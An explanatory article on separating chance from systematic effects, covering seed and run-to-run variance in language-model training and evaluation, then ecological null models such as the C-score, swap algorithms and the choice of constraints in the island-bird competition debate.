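# Replicate training runs and null models: telling chance from systematic structure in model behaviour

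## Background: training runs, seeds and tests against chance

Training a language model is a random process, so running the same program on the same data with new random choices produces a different model. Some of what a tester finds in that model comes from the data and the method and would appear in any other model made the same way, while the rest is due to chance. To tell the two apart, researchers mainly use replicate training runs and null models, a method from ecology.

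Suppose a company trains two language models, each once and with a different method, and tests them for an unwanted behaviour, such as inventing a source. The first model does this in 12% of its answers and the second in 7%. The second method may be better, but the five-point difference could also come from the choice of test questions, from random variation in each model's answers, or from a lucky training run for one model and an unlucky one for the other.

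### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start at random values. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far its predictions are off (the loss), shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch.

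Developers train a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for general readers. In pretraining, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model to its use. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones.

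One fully documented example is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, followed by two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each. It then went through fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and cost roughly $2.75 million. The team ran some of the post-training stages several times, but used different settings each time to pick the best, so these runs show little about how much results vary when one method is repeated.

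A recipe is everything the trainer chooses, namely the data, the architecture, the training method and its settings. A run is one complete execution of a recipe and yields one model. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, similarly defines a training configuration as including everything necessary for training except the random seed. The seed is a number that starts the program's random-number generator. Because the generator is deterministic, the same seed always gives the same sequence of "random" numbers and so fixes every random choice written into the program. Replicate runs are several runs of one recipe that differ in their random choices.

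Replicate runs are rare for large models mainly because they are expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) is typical. It uses one run per configuration for its main experiments because of limited computing power, and checks a single configuration with two extra seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025) also treats retraining large models with new seeds as too expensive, and instead estimates noise from the last checkpoints of a single run.

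### Where chance enters

According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022), a seed typically sets the initialisation, meaning the random starting values of the parameters. It can also set the data order, which is the order and grouping in which training examples reach the model. And it can determine which units of the network dropout disables at each step to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) notes that a model that sees each text only once overfits very little, so developers of large language models have mostly given up dropout, and many current recipes lack this source of chance.

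Runs can also differ because of the order in which numbers are added, which the seed does not always control. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a different order can give a different sum. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Graphics processors split long sums among many cores, and in some operations, including one common in language model training, the cores' shares are added in the order they finish. The same program with the same seed can therefore produce slightly different numbers from one run to the next, which is why Bethard warns that a fixed seed does not guarantee the same result.

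Whether such tiny differences matter depends on what one measures. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit in the starting parameters led to very different final models. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), however, repeated language-model runs under the same nominal seed, and the repeats ended within 0.0029 of the originals in loss. These findings are compatible because models with nearly the same loss can still behave differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), for instance, 278 models that differed only in their seeds reached similar loss in pretraining but generalised very differently after fine-tuning.

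Chance also enters after training, when someone uses the model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software samples one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is; at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, a public service may give different answers to the same question. According to Thinking Machines, this usually happens because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch changes the order in which numbers are added.

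### Questions, answers and runs

A figure such as 12% therefore carries three separate uncertainties, and published error bars often cover only one or two of them.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population of questions that the tester could equally well have used. The tester wants to know the model's average score over that population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If A has an even chance of getting a randomly drawn question right, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two questions could easily be due to chance. This holds even if each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

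A model's answers to the same question usually vary, which adds uncertainty to its score. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Miller calculates that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. In this case, no number of answers can cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour under test, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the part of the variance that comes from the questions.

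Chance also enters through the training run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between recipes. They had assumed, without checking, that repeating a recipe would give the same score. They then trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The questions stayed the same and the software always took the most probable token, so any spread came from training. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The share of answers that lacked the requested final line, an unwanted behaviour much like the one in the opening example, was 10%, 41% and 3%. If the three models had come from different recipes, almost anyone would have attributed the difference to the recipes.

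The relative sizes of the three uncertainties vary considerably from case to case, and a single training run is not enough to estimate how much training contributes. In the Greek study, the usual error bar for 1,000 questions was ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos judged the variation from training to be about twice as large. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) puts seed variation and test-set variation at about the same size. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a fixed model's score had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 points across new sets of answers, and three training runs differed by only 0.3 points.

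One run can also outscore another by luck in which questions the test includes, even when the two models are equally good overall. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. Accuracy on the fixed test set varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimates that accuracy on the whole population of images varied by only about 0.03. The runs were almost equally good but made their mistakes on different images. Runs that did well on one half of the test set did no better than average on the other half.

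Wang groups the training seed with the sampling of answers because a tester could in theory draw a new seed for every prediction. For a claim about training recipes, it is safer to treat them separately, since another training run may cost millions while sampling another answer costs very little.

### Testing a gap against chance

The standard deviation measures how widely individual values vary. The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from the true average, and for independent values it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. The three Greek scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the standard error of their mean is 4.4/√3, or 2.5. With twelve runs the standard error would fall to about 1.3, but the standard deviation would stay near 4.4, because more runs do not make any one run more predictable.

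Miller gives the standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). If each model in the opening example answered 500 questions, the standard errors are 1.5 points for the 12% and 1.1 points for the 7%. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.8 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from 1.4 to 8.6 points.

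A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect to find; in this case, that the two models would show the behaviour equally often over the whole population of questions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.) By convention many researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. A Type I error is finding a difference where there is none, and under this convention it should happen in 5% of the comparisons between equal models. A Type II error is missing a difference that exists. Its probability depends on the size of the difference and the amount of data, as the same 12% and 7% show for tests of three lengths:

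| Questions per model | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap | p-value | Chance of missing a true gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 points | −3.1 to 13.1 | 0.23 | 77% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 1.4 to 8.6 | 0.007 | 23% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 3.2 to 6.8 | below 0.001 | below 0.1% |

These figures treat the two sets of questions as separate. If both models answered the same questions, a tester can make a paired comparison, question by question, and usually detect smaller gaps. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in a separate comparison and by 8 points in a paired one. If the models also answer each question repeatedly, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

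With 500 questions, the company can be fairly confident that its two models differ. But it wanted to compare the recipes, and the null hypothesis for that comparison is that both recipes show the behaviour equally often on average over many runs. The p-value of 0.007 for the models does not settle this, because the calculation leaves out variation between runs. Suppose both recipes average 9.5%, and single runs vary around this average with a standard deviation of 3 points. A test that allows only for variation between questions would then find a significant difference between these equal recipes about 43% of the time, instead of 5%. With 2,000 questions the rate rises to about 68%, because the longer test measures the two models more precisely and so detects more of the chance differences between them.

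van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give this as a reason why conclusions from single training runs may mislead, and they assembled ten runs at each of five model sizes so that others could study the variation. One run per recipe gives no estimate of it at all.

Any test against chance needs a reference distribution, a set of values to compare with the observed one. Researchers can get this without a formula by using a null model or replicate runs. A null model randomises the observed data many times, keeping some of their features and removing the process of interest. If the observed value lies outside the range of nearly all the randomised values, chance and the preserved features are not enough to explain it. For replicate runs, researchers train several models with the same recipe but new random choices, and measure each model in the same way. The spread of the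 results shows how much a measurement can vary when the recipe stays the same.

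## How an ecological null model is built and used

Null models became common in ecology in the late 1970s, during a dispute over whether a list of which birds live on which islands can show that the birds compete. If two species need the same food, one may keep the other off its islands, so the two would rarely be found together across an archipelago. But some species will rarely share an island just by chance, so ecologists needed to know how often this would happen without competition.

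### The dispute over island birds

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond described how birds are distributed across the Bismarck Archipelago, a group of islands near New Guinea. Some pairs of similar species never lived on the same island, even though their islands were interspersed. Diamond compared this pattern to a checkerboard and argued that competition maintains it, because the species that already lives on an island prevents the other from settling there. For example, among two small nectar-feeding birds, the Bismarck black myzomela lives on 23 of the 41 surveyed islands and the black sunbird on 14, but no island has both.

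If these two species had settled at random, with every island equally likely, the chance of no overlap would be less than 1 in 10 million. But a lack of overlap means very little for rarer species. Under the same assumption, two species that each live on three of the 41 islands would share no island 79% of the time, so an archipelago with many rare species will contain many pairs that never overlap. The 150 land and freshwater birds of the Bismarcks form 11,175 pairs. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, counted 1,511 pairs that never share an island. In 1,484 of these, the two species belong to different genera and are less likely to be close competitors.

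In 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff asked how many such pairs would arise without competition. They randomly shuffled the records of several archipelagos while keeping the number of species on each island and the number of islands each species occupied. Many of the real patterns resembled the shuffled ones, so they concluded that Diamond's rules did not follow from the patterns. Diamond and Michael Gilpin replied in 1982 that the real faunas were far from random. They argued that testing all pairs of species dilutes the evidence, because it mixes the few pairs that could compete with thousands that could not. They also objected that competition may have shaped the totals that the shuffling kept. The choice of what to keep can change the result of the test.

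### The procedure

In their 1996 book *Null Models in Ecology*, Nicholas Gotelli and Gary Graves define a null model as one that generates patterns by randomising ecological data or by sampling at random from a known or imagined distribution. Its constraints are the features of the data that it holds constant.

A null model leaves out only the process of interest and need not treat everything else as random. In Connor and Simberloff's version, large islands still have more species than small ones, and common birds still live on more islands than rare ones, but where one species lives has no influence on where another settles.

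The data take the form of a presence–absence matrix, a table with a row for each species and a column for each site. A cell contains 1 if the species lives at the site and 0 if it does not. Gotelli (2000), in *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns*, sets out the test in seven steps:

1. Turn the theory into a prediction about the matrix. Competition theory usually predicts that species share sites less often than they would if each had colonised the sites independently.
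2. Choose a metric, a single number that summarises the pattern.
3. Calculate the metric for the observed matrix.
4. Randomise the matrix within the constraints and calculate the metric again.
5. Repeat step 4 many times, typically 1,000. The randomised matrices form the null ensemble, and their metric values are the reference distribution.
6. Find the tail probability, which is the share of randomised values at least as extreme as the observed one.
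7. Use the result to judge the original theory.

Gotelli rejects the null hypothesis if the observed value falls in the top or bottom 5% of the randomised values, so the test should reject about 10% of random matrices. If the theory predicts a direction in advance, as competition theory does, a tester can use only the tail in that direction and keep the Type I error rate at 5%.

The number of repeats determines how precisely the tester knows the reference distribution. With 1,000 repeats, an estimated tail probability of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so a borderline result can fall on either side of the threshold depending on the random numbers. If none of the 1,000 values reaches the observed one, the tail probability is probably below a few in a thousand, but not zero. More repeats reduce this imprecision with little extra computation, but they add no evidence about the birds,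 because every randomised matrix comes from the same set of observations.

Ecologists often also report a standardised effect size, which is the observed value minus the mean of the randomised values, divided by their standard deviation. A value of 2 means the observed metric is two standard deviations above the null model's mean. Standardising makes it easier to compare archipelagos of different sizes.

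### The C-score

A common metric for competition is the C-score, or checkerboard score, which Lewi Stone and Alan Roberts introduced in 1990. For species i and k it takes the product

(Sᵢ − Q)(Sₖ − Q),

where Sᵢ and Sₖ are the numbers of sites that each species occupies and Q is the number of sites they share. The C-score of the whole matrix is the mean of this product over all pairs of species.

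The first factor counts the sites where species i lives without k, and the second counts the sites where k lives without i. Their product is the number of ways to pick one site of each kind, and each such pair is a checkerboard unit, a two-by-two checkerboard of species and sites. If two species live on three sites each, the product is 9 when they share no site, 4 when they share one, 1 when they share two and 0 when they share all three. A high C-score means the species are segregated, and a low one means they tend to occur together.

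A simpler metric is the number of perfect checkerboards, meaning pairs of species that never share a site. It is closer to Diamond's original idea, but it ignores pairs that share only one or two sites when they could have shared ten. This count and the C-score can disagree on the same matrix. Gotelli took the records of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands, generated 10,000 randomised versions, and kept the one with the most perfect checkerboards. It had 98, against an average of about 90, but its C-score was 2.65, slightly below the average of 2.73. A tester who tries several metrics and reports the most striking one has several chances to find a pattern in random data, which is a good reason to choose the metric before looking at the results.

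### A worked example

Gotelli illustrates the method with an invented matrix of five species and six sites. The matrix is small enough to list every possible randomisation instead of sampling them.

| Species | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
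| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Five species form ten pairs. Species C never shares a site with any other species, so its pairs contribute 3 × 2 = 6 with A, 1 × 2 = 2 with B, 2 × 1 = 2 with D and 2 × 3 = 6 with E. Species A and E share sites 1 and 2, and each has one site without the other, so they contribute 1 × 1 = 1. The remaining five pairs contribute 0 because each includes B or D, which live only on site 2, where A and E also live. The total is 17, which divided by ten pairs gives a C-score of 1.7.

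Whether 1.7 is high depends on the scores of the other matrices with the same row and column totals. *Exact sampling and counting for fixed-margin matrices* (2013) describes the uniform distribution over these matrices, where each is equally likely, as a sensible null model because some species are more widespread than others and some habitats are larger.

Sites 3 to 6 have one species each, so species can occur together only on sites 1 and 2. The C-score therefore depends on which species is missing from site 2 and which two live on site 1. In the observed matrix, C is missing from site 2, and A and E live on site 1. A and E then need one more site each and C needs two, so there are 12 ways to divide the last four sites among them. Counting every case this way gives 22 matrices with A missing from site 2, 78 with B, 36 with C, 78 with D and 22 with E, for a total of 236.

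| Sum over pairs | C-score | Missing from site 2 | Number of matrices | Share with this score or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.4 | B or D | 96 | 100% |
| 15 | 1.5 | B or D | 60 | 59% |
| 16 | 1.6 | C | 24 | 34% |
| 17 (observed) | 1.7 | C | 12 | 24% |
| 18 | 1.8 | A or E | 24 | 19% |
| 19 | 1.9 | A or E | 12 | 8.5% |
| 21 | 2.1 | A or E | 8 | 3.4% |

The C-scores of the 236 possible matrices have a mean of 1.551 and a standard deviation of 0.184, so the standardised effect size is (1.7 − 1.551)/0.184, or 0.81. Of these matrices, 56 are at least as segregated as the observed one, so the upper-tail probability is 56/236, or 0.24. There is therefore no good reason, based on the C-score, to think that these species avoid one another.

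The test could hardly have detected anything, so this result does not show that the species do not affect one another. Only the eight matrices with a score of 2.1 have a tail probability below 0.05, so the test would have missed competition if it had produced any of the other 228. Larger matrices allow many more arrangements and give the test more power. Gotelli started from a strongly segregated matrix of 20 species and 20 sites and scrambled it step by step. With the C-score and constant row and column totals, the result stayed significant until about half of the cells had changed places.

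The example also shows why a standardised effect size cannot replace the tail probability. A score of 2.1 lies 2.98 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, the probability of a score at least that high would be about 0.001, but here it is 0.034 because the distribution is skewed, with 96 of the 236 matrices at the lowest possible score and a long tail of higher scores.

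The result depends on the metric. The observed matrix has four perfect checkerboards, all involving C, and 116 of the 236 matrices (49%) have the same number, while none has more. Someone who noticed that C lives alone could instead count the matrices in which that happens, which is 12 of 236, or 5%. That figure looks much more impressive than 24%, but the question was chosen after seeing the data, and if B or D had been the solitary species, the same person would probably have asked about B or D.

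### Randomising larger matrices

The number of possible matrices grows so quickly with matrix size that listing them becomes impractical. *Exact sampling and counting* shows that exact methods still work for many real datasets, but most ecologists draw a random sample of matrices by making many small changes to the observed one.

The usual change is a swap. The program picks two species and two sites and checks whether they form a checkerboard unit, in which each species lives on only one of the two sites and the species live on different sites. If they do, it exchanges the sites. In the worked example, A lives on site 1 but not site 5, and C lives on site 5 but not site 1. The swap moves A to site 5 and C to site 1. Each species still has the same number of sites and each site the same number of species, but the C-score falls from 1.7 to 1.6. A long enough series of swaps can reach every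 matrix with the same totals.

The first few matrices in such a series still closely resemble the observed one, so the program discards them. Gotelli made 1,000 swaps before keeping any matrix, then kept the result of every further swap. Consecutive matrices differ in only four cells, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent draws. Connor and colleagues instead attempted a million swaps between each matrix they kept and the next.

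A subtler problem is that the sampler may visit some matrices more often than others. The tail probability is a share of the null ensemble, so it is correct only if every matrix is equally likely to be sampled. If the sampler oversamples matrices with low scores, an ordinary observed score will look unusually high, and the test will indicate segregation in random data. Oversampling matrices with high scores will make the test miss real segregation.

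Simple swapping has the second fault. The swaps available in a matrix are its checkerboard units, and their number is the sum over pairs in the table above. The observed matrix has 17 swaps, the least segregated matrices have 14 and the most segregated have 21. A sampler that makes one of the available swaps at every step will, in the long run, visit each matrix in proportion to its number of swaps, so it visits each of the most segregated matrices 1.5 times as often as each of the least segregated. In the worked example, this raises the mean C-score from 1.55 to 1.57 and the tail probability from 0.24 to 0.28. The guide to EcoSimR, a software package for ecological null models, also describes the bias of the original swap method as small.

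István Miklós and János Podani published a simple correction, the trial swap, in 2004. The program picks two species and two sites at random, and if no swap is possible, it leaves the matrix unchanged and counts it again. The example has 10 pairs of species and 15 pairs of sites, which gives 150 possible picks. The observed matrix allows a swap in 17 of them and stays unchanged in the other 133. A matrix with fewer possible swaps is harder to reach, but the sampler stays there longer. These two effects cancel exactly, so every matrix has the same long-run frequency.

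The ordinary swap method is slow because most attempted swaps change nothing. EcoSimR uses a faster method called Curveball, which takes two species at a time and reshuffles between them all the sites where only one of them lives. *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019) introduces another method, Rectangle Loop, which made 4 to 31 times as many successful swaps as the ordinary method in the same computing time.

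Researchers can also build each random matrix by filling in an empty table one cell at a time. Sanderson, Moulton and Selfridge (1998) proposed such a method in *Null matrices and the analysis of species co-occurrences* and concluded that earlier results were "generally flawed". Their algorithm became known as the Knight's Tour, after the chess puzzle. It adds species to randomly chosen cells as long as the totals allow, and when it gets stuck it removes the most recent entries and tries again.

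The algorithm always produces matrices with the right totals, but it does not produce them equally often. For example, only five matrices fit a table of three species and three sites with row totals of 1, 2 and 1 and the same column totals. One has an empty centre cell and a 1 in the middle of each side, and the other four have a 1 in the centre. Each should appear 20% of the time. But the algorithm picks its first cell from all nine, and only four of those can lead to the matrix with the empty centre, so that matrix appears 14.8% of the time and each of the others 21.3%. Simple swapping has the opposite bias, producing the matrix with the empty centre 25% of the time and each of the others 18.75%.

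On real data, the choice of sampler changed the conclusion. For the birds of Vanuatu (56 species on 28 islands), a metric based on the number of islands that pairs of species share had an observed value of 148.85. Swapping gave a random average of about 147.8, and the observed value was significantly higher. The Knight's Tour gave an average of about 150.5, which made the observed value look unremarkable. Other ecologists then altered the filling method to remove entries at random, which eliminates the bias in small examples. The average was then 147.9. The earlier finding was therefore sound, and bias in the Knight's Tour had obscured a real departure from the null model.

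### From a significant result to a cause

In the West Indian finch data, the observed C-score is 3.79, while matrices with the same totals average 2.75. Gotelli found a tail probability below 0.001, so the finches share islands less often than expected under the null model. However, the number of perfect checkerboards, 91, is not significantly higher than the null average of 89.3. Gotelli also tested ants from 25 small traps in a field in Virginia. Their C-score was 2.07 against a null average of 2.00, well within the range of chance.

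The finch result rules out independent colonisation within the given totals as a full explanation, but it does not show that competition is the cause. According to the EcoSimR guide, species can also be segregated because they need different habitats or cannot reach the same places. The null model leaves out all of these processes, so any of them can produce a significant result. The C-score is also an average over all species pairs, and the guide notes that a matrix that is segregated overall usually contains some pairs that occur together more often than expected by chance.

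Geography mattered a great deal for Diamond's birds, but a presence–absence matrix does not record where the islands are. Two species at opposite ends of an archipelago therefore look the same as two species on neighbouring, alternating islands, and only the alternating pattern is a checkerboard in Diamond's sense. Connor and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that the matrix approach, which Connor and Simberloff had introduced, had caused some of the confusion between the two patterns. They searched the birds of the Bismarcks, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu again for true checkerboards, which they defined as pairs of species that shared no island, shared at least one island group (where such groups were defined), and had ranges that overlapped more than the null model predicted.

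In the Bismarcks, 27 of the 102 pairs from the same genus (26%) never share an island, compared with 13% of pairs from different genera. This difference is weaker support for Diamond than it seems, because in 17 of the 27 pairs the two ranges do not overlap at all. Only two of the remaining ten pairs had more overlap than the null model's average, and neither was significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.2. The Solomon Islands had no true checkerboards within a genus, and in Vanuatu every pair from the same genus shared at least one island. Connor and colleagues estimate that the test had a 54% chance of detecting a single true checkerboard in the Bismarcks and a 75% chance if there were three, so it could have missed a few cases. But only ten pairs there were still candidates, so the pattern cannot be widespread.

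Diamond and two co-authors reached a different conclusion in *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species*. They tested each pair of species separately against a million random communities, which avoids the dilution that Diamond and Gilpin had criticised. They found that pairs from the same genus were more likely than other pairs to share unusually few islands. Connor and colleagues, who also accounted for how much the species' ranges overlap, found no difference between related and unrelated pairs.

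## Choosing what to hold fixed in a null model

When Connor and Simberloff shuffled the records of which bird species lived on which islands, they held fixed the number of islands per species and the number of species per island. An ecologist could also fix only one of these, or neither. Each choice makes a different assumption about what an archipelago without competition would look like, and on some data the choice determines the result of the test.

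### Nine null models

Gotelli arranged the options in a grid. A null model can treat the species totals (the rows of the matrix) in three ways, and the site totals (the columns) in the same three ways, which gives nine models:

- Fixed: every randomised matrix has exactly the observed totals.
- Proportional: the totals can vary, but the program places records with probabilities proportional to the observed totals, so a common species usually stays common.
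- Equiprobable: the program ignores the observed totals and treats all species, or all sites, alike.

In the worked example of five species and six sites, species A has three of the ten records and site 2 has four. If species and sites are both equiprobable, each cell has a 1 in 30 chance of receiving the first record. If both are proportional, the chance is 3/10 × 4/10, or 12%, for species A on site 2, compared with 1% for species B on site 3.

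Equiprobable sites make sense for standardised samples, such as equal plots in one field, where one plot may hold more species than another by chance. They make less sense for islands, because a large island can support more species than a small one.

Gotelli measured how often tests using each null model detect a pattern in random data. Gotelli generated four kinds of random matrix from the West Indian finch matrix, which has 55 records. The first kind scattered the 55 records over the whole table. The other three kept each species' number of islands but placed the species independently of one another. Species were equally likely to be placed on any island in one kind, more likely on islands with more finch species in another, and more likely on larger islands in the last. Gotelli tested 100 matrices of each kind with every combination of null model and metric. A sound test should reject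 the null hypothesis for about 10% of them.

| Species totals | Site totals | Random matrices rejected, average over metrics | Random matrices rejected, C-score only | Mean C-score for the finches | Upper-tail probability of the observed 3.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equiprobable | Equiprobable | 49% | 76% | 7.21 | 1.000 |
| Equiprobable | Proportional | 43% | 73% | 6.57 | 1.000 |
| Equiprobable | Fixed | 70% | 77% | 7.30 | 1.000 |
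| Proportional | Equiprobable | 43% | 73% | 5.74 | 0.974 |
| Proportional | Proportional | 40% | 56% | 5.11 | 0.920 |
| Proportional | Fixed | 57% | 76% | 5.76 | 0.983 |
| Fixed | Equiprobable | 6% | 8% | 2.93 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed | Proportional | 14% | 27% | 2.52 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 6% | 10% | 2.75 | below 0.001 |

Tests using the unconstrained model, with species and sites both equiprobable, rejected 49% of the random matrices on average. Tests using the fixed-fixed model, which keeps both the species and site totals, rejected 6%. Most of this difference came from fixing the species totals, since the rejection rate was at least 40% for every model that let them vary.

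The design favoured models with fixed species totals, because three of the four kinds of random matrix also had them. The unconstrained model itself generated the remaining kind, so it should have rejected only about 10% of those matrices. Its average rejection rate with the C-score was 76%, so it must have rejected nearly all the others. The model is a valid test of whether records are scattered completely at random, but a rejection is weak evidence of competition, because a mixture of common and rare species is enough to cause one. Ulrich and Gotelli (2013), in *Pattern detection in null model analysis*, argue that species probably differ in how common they are whether or not they interact.

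### Opposite results from the same finches

The finches' C-score of 3.79 is well above the fixed-fixed mean of 2.75, so by that standard the species avoid one another. But the same score is far below the unconstrained mean of 7.21, which would mean they share islands more often than expected by chance.

The unconstrained model produces much higher C-scores because it evens out differences in how common the species are. The real finches range from species found on a single island to very widespread ones. For a given number of records, a pair of species adds most to the C-score when the two are equally common. For example, two species that share no islands and have six records between them contribute 3 × 3 = 9 if each has three, but only 5 × 1 = 5 if one has five.

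Counting perfect checkerboards, which are pairs of species that never share an island, gives the opposite result under the same unconstrained model. The finches have 91 such pairs, against a mean of 71.2 in the randomised matrices (p = 0.001), so they look segregated. Rare species explain this result too, and the excess is no longer significant when both totals are fixed.

The treatment of sites changed the result for the Virginia ants, where 13 of the 25 traps caught nothing. With fixed species totals and proportional sites, the program never puts an ant in a trap that was empty in the real data. The mean simulated C-score was 1.67, so the observed 2.07 looked significantly high (p = 0.007). With equiprobable sites, the simulated mean was 2.15 and the observed score was not unusual. Gotelli considers the second model more appropriate for these data. He generally recommends fixing both species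 and site totals for lists of island species, but only species totals for standardised samples.

Researchers in other fields face the same choice when they randomise networks of genes or neurons. According to *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016), null models have tended to differ slightly between applications, which makes the findings very difficult to compare.

### Nestedness

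A set of islands is nested if the species on each island also live on every island that has more species. In 1993 Wirt Atmar and Bruce Patterson proposed that this pattern arises when species die out in a regular order as habitat shrinks. In their null model, every species had the same probability of occurring on every island.

In *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*, Gotelli and Ulrich object that this model removes much more than orderly extinction. If some species are common and some islands are rich, the common species will occur on most islands and the rare ones mainly on rich islands, a pattern that already looks fairly nested. Most real matrices are significantly nested when compared with unconstrained randomisations. Ulrich and Gotelli (2007) report in *Null model analysis of species nestedness patterns* that the share falls to about 10% when both totals are fixed.

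The lower figure shows that differences between species and between sites could explain much of the apparent nestedness. Orderly extinction may still be common, because it could have produced those differences.

### The Narcissus effect

The same problem applies to competition. Suppose a finch would live on ten islands if it had no competitors, but another species has driven it from six of them. It is now observed on four, so a null model that fixes species totals places it on four islands in every randomised matrix. The test therefore takes the loss of six islands as given. Robert Colwell and David Winkler called this the Narcissus effect in 1984, because the data used to build the null model already reflect the competition the test is meant to detect.

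Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, classes the Narcissus effect as a Type II error because it hides a real pattern. The opposite error, finding patterns in random data, is called the Jack Horner effect.

Gotelli answers the objection with error rates. Letting species totals vary produces many false positives, while a test that fixes them can still find strong patterns, even in the partly scrambled matrices described earlier.

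This reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that the fixed-fixed model can detect competition that changes which species live together, but the model cannot detect a process that changes only the totals, such as competition that limits every island to about the same number of species. Gotelli suggests testing for this separately with the variance ratio, which compares the variation in species numbers between sites with the variation expected if species were independent. Row and column totals determine this ratio, so it is the same in every fixed-fixed randomisation, and the test has to let the site totals vary. When Gotelli fixed only the species totals, species numbers were not unusually even across sites for either the finches or the ants.

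### The trade-off between errors

Every added constraint reduces the number of matrices in the null ensemble. The worked example has ten records in 30 cells, which can be arranged in 30,045,015 ways. Fixing the species totals leaves 216,000, and fixing the site totals as well leaves 236. The remaining matrices are more like the observed one, so ordinary differences between species are less likely to cause a Type I error, but a real effect is also harder to detect.

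In the extreme case, a perfectly nested matrix can never test as significantly nested under the fixed-fixed model. If one species in such a matrix lives on a site where another is absent, the second never lives anywhere without the first. The matrix therefore contains no checkerboard unit to swap, and no other matrix has the same row and column totals. The null ensemble has only one member, so the tail probability is 1. This is another reason not to read the 10% figure as the share of archipelagos that are nested.

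Gotelli and Ulrich consider the trade-off unavoidable and prefer to limit Type I errors. They argue that ecologists should not invoke a biological mechanism if a simple random model without it produces the same pattern. They also note that most of these data are observational rather than experimental, which makes causal inferences less certain. Other ecologists worry more about missed effects. Steven Presley and colleagues, for example, recommended the unconstrained model in 2010 because of the Narcissus effect.

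The better choice depends on what a rejection is supposed to show. Fixing the totals is safer for claiming that species affect one another, because a test against the unconstrained model rejects so many matrices in which species are independent. If the test with fixed totals does not reject, competition may still have shaped the totals.

### Metrics that disagree

Two ecologists can use the same null model and still reach different conclusions if they measure the pattern differently. Gotelli and Ulrich give an example of ten species on six sites, tested with three common measures of nestedness:

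| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | The smallest number of gaps to fill to make the matrix perfectly nested | Significantly nested |
| Temperature | How far unexpected presences and absences lie from the boundary of a perfectly nested matrix | Neither nested nor anti-nested |
| NODF | How fully the records of rarer species and poorer sites overlap with those of commoner species and richer sites | Significantly anti-nested |

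The three results were the same under the fixed-fixed and the unconstrained model, so a better choice of constraints would not have resolved the disagreement between them. The metrics also disagreed across 435 published matrices. The discrepancy metric classified 40 as nested that NODF classified as anti-nested, and only one was classified as nested by all three metrics.

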